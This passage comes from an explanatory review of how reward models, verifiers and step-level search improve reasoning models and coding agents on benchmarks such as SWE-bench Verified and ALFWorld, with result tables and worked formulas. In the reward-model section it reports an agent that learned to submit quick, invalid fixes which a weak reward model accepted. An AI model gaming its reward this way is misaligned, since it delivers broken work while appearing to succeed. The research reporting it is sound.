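| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (ordinary) | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |

On easy problems, short answers were more accurate for every model. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right twice as often when it reasoned for longer, so keeping its shortest answers would discard the more accurate ones. To decide when to keep the shortest answers, a developer would have to know in advance which problems are hard.

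Agarwal and colleagues sort the reasoning models into those that can sustain long reasoning and those that can't. This division is shaky because R1-32B counts as a long reasoner by a single percentage point on hard problems, and only Qwen3-32B shows a large advantage for long answers.

Their explanation is that group-based reinforcement learning can favour the wrong lengths. Some versions of the update divide the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Each word of a long wrong answer then gets a weaker penalty than each word of a short one, so training does little to discourage rambling. This is plausible, but DAPO-32B showed the same preference for short answers as DeepSeek-R1, even though its training method was meant to reduce that bias.

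No single method was best for all the models, but the best method for each kind of model kept improving with more computation. Reasoning models can therefore benefit from extra samples even if beam search gives poor results. OpenAI's o1, for instance, gained a lot from extra samples on the AIME.

### Putting the reward model into training

A developer can also use a reward model's scores to train the policy, so that it prefers the better actions from the start. Choudhury did this in rounds. In each round, the current policy made 10,000 attempts, a reward model learned to predict the value of its actions, and the policy then trained to maximise:

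average of Q(s, a) − b × KL(new policy, old policy)

Q is the reward model's score, and b sets the strength of the KL penalty. If training worked perfectly, the new policy would be:

π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / b) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old policy in the banana-chip purchase clicks the plain banana crisps with probability 3/8 and the strawberry crisps with probability 5/8. The reward model scores the clicks 0.60 and 0.20, and b is 0.25. The weights are then 3/8 × e^2.4 ≈ 4.13 and 5/8 × e^0.8 ≈ 1.39, so the new policy would click the plain crisps 75% of the time.

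A search can produce the same probabilities without any training by multiplying the old ones by exp(Q / b) at every step. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this form to choose a coding agent's next action. Training can therefore, in theory, store in the policy a preference that search must calculate each time. But training only approximates the formula in practice, and a search that always takes the top-scoring candidate can favor high-scoring actions more strongly than the trained policy does.

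Choudhury's results on ALFWorld show both effects. The search chose the best of 16 candidate actions at each step.

| Policy | Alone | With search | Games added by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 64.9% | 67.9% | 4 |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14 |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 4 |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 4 |

In the first two rounds, the new policy alone matched or beat the previous policy with search. In the third, it fell one game short. Only the first round used the same reward model for search and training. The later rounds also used new attempts and a new reward model, so the results don't cleanly test whether training can replace search.

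Search after round 1 solved 14 more games, a surprisingly large gain given that it used the reward model the policy had just trained against. Training had therefore not gained everything it could from the reward model. By the end, search and training together solved 35 more games than the first policy alone, and 31 of these remained when search was turned off.

SWE-World's reward model also supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. This use is fair because the official fixes for training tasks are available. Reinforcement learning raised the 32B agent's score from 52.0% to 55.0% and a 4B agent's from 25.6% to 30.0%, both with a single attempt and no search.

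The quality of the reward model mattered a great deal. In a smaller comparison, a reward model that wrote out its reasoning judged 71.2% of attempts correctly, compared with only 57.8% for one that didn't. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent with the weaker kind, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter after about 20 training steps because it had learned to submit quick, invalid fixes that the reward model accepted.

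### Rewarding progress as well as success

SWE-TRACE combines a reward model with real tests. For each task, one model writes a list of criteria, such as which files the agent should change and how many steps it should need. A reward model then scores the finished attempt from 0 to 1 by how well it meets them. The total reward is:

- failed attempt: (1 − γ) × score
- successful attempt: γ + (1 − γ) × score

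With γ at 0.8, for example, failures score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 0.8 and 1. A success always scores higher than a failure, but the agent can also learn which failures came closer to succeeding. This addresses a weakness of the group-relative update described earlier, with which the agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails.

The safeguard doesn't work, though, when every attempt at a task fails. Suppose four failed attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, which give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The highest-scoring failure is reinforced almost as strongly as a single success among four attempts, which has an advantage of +1.73. On tasks that the agent never solves, it therefore trains entirely on the reward model's scores, however little weight they have in the reward.

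Han and colleagues also used search to produce training data. They created artificial bugs, so they knew the correct fix for each. At every step, a strong model proposed several kinds of action, such as finding the fault, inspecting code or editing it. A program with access to the tests and the fix tried these actions in copies of the environment and kept the most useful one, favouring short actions and penalising repetition. After a successful fix, the researchers removed the steps that hadn't contributed and trained the agent to imitate the rest.

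The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified for two base models. Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the agent that had imitated the search results.

| Version | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating ordinary successes | 33.6% | 56.4% |
| Imitating what search found | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests and reward model | 38.9% | 63.5% |
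| The same agent with step-level search | 40.7% | 71.2% |

Imitating the search results added 4.2 points for the small model and 2.8 for the large one, and neither needed to search afterwards. The agents also took about 10% fewer steps and generated 21% to 29% fewer tokens. The paper doesn't report how often the strong model would have solved the practice tasks with and without search, so we can't calculate how much of the original search gain the agents kept. Some of the improvement may come from cutting out wasted steps, which doesn't require search.

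The reward model added 2.4 to 2.7 points over using tests alone. That is only 12 to 14 tasks, so some of it could be luck. After reinforcement learning with tests alone, the small model scored lower than the agent it started from.

At test time, the agent uses the same reward model to score several possible actions before carrying any out. For the 30B model, this was both faster and slightly more accurate than running whole attempts in parallel:

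| Method, 30B model | Success rate | Minutes per task | Actions run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| Parallel attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| Step-level search | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

The 1.3-point lead over parallel attempts could easily be chance, but the saving in time is large. The accuracy is hard to interpret because the model that writes the criteria takes the test suite as an input, and it is unclear whether that includes the hidden tests that grade the task. Han and colleagues write that this model works without knowing the answer, but if it does see the hidden tests, the 71.2% has a milder version of SWE-World's problem.

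### Does search add less to a better agent?

The formula for a yes-or-no verifier predicts that the gain from selection should first rise and then fall as the policy improves. Take the earlier verifier that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. With unlimited attempts, the chance of submitting a correct one is 4p / (1 + 3p), where p is the success rate of a single attempt:

| One attempt | With selection | Gain |
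|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 33% | 67% | 33 points |
| 60% | 86% | 26 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

The gain with this verifier is largest when one attempt in three succeeds. It is smaller for a very weak policy, because there are few correct attempts to choose from, and for a very strong one, because there are few failures to correct.

Choudhury's gains of 4, 14, 4 and 4 games roughly follow this pattern, although the peak comes later than the formula suggests. The coding results are harder to compare because, although they all come from SWE-bench Verified, they use different verifiers and numbers of attempts.

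| Agent | One attempt | With selection | Attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 32B | 20.6% | 32.0% | 16 | 11.4 |
| R2E-Gym, 32B | 34.4% | 49.4% | 16 | 15.0 |
| SWE-TRACE, 4B | 38.9% | 40.2% | several | 1.3 |
| DeepSWE-Preview, 32B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 16 | 16.8 |
| SWE-Lego, 32B | 52.6% | 58.8% | 16 | 6.2 |
| SWE-World, 32B, older verifier | 55.0% | 59.6% | 8 | 4.6 |
| SWE-Hero, 32B | 60.1% | 64.6% | 32 | 4.5 |
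| SWE-TRACE, 30B | 63.5% | 69.9% | several | 6.4 |

Most agents that solved fewer than half of the tasks gained over 11 points, and the stronger ones gained between 4 and 7. The exception is SWE-TRACE, where the stronger agent gained far more than the weaker one. With even stronger agents, whose attempts already succeeded 76.1% of the time on average, Kwok and colleagues' LLM-as-a-Verifier gained only 2.1 points.

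Less room for improvement explains only part of the decline. A perfect selector would have added 22 points to the single-attempt score of SWE-Gym's agent with 16 attempts, and almost 20 points to that of the 32B SWE-Hero agent with 32. Yet SWE-Gym's verifier raised its own agent's score by 11.4 points and SWE-Hero's by only 3.7. R2E-Gym's execution-free verifier similarly raised its own agent's score by 8.4 points and SWE-Hero's by 3.7.

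A stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot. But both verifiers had also been trained on attempts by much weaker agents, and Pan and colleagues found that a verifier did worse when its training data included no attempts by the agent it had to judge. Retraining the old verifiers on SWE-Hero's attempts would show how much of the lost gain can be recovered.
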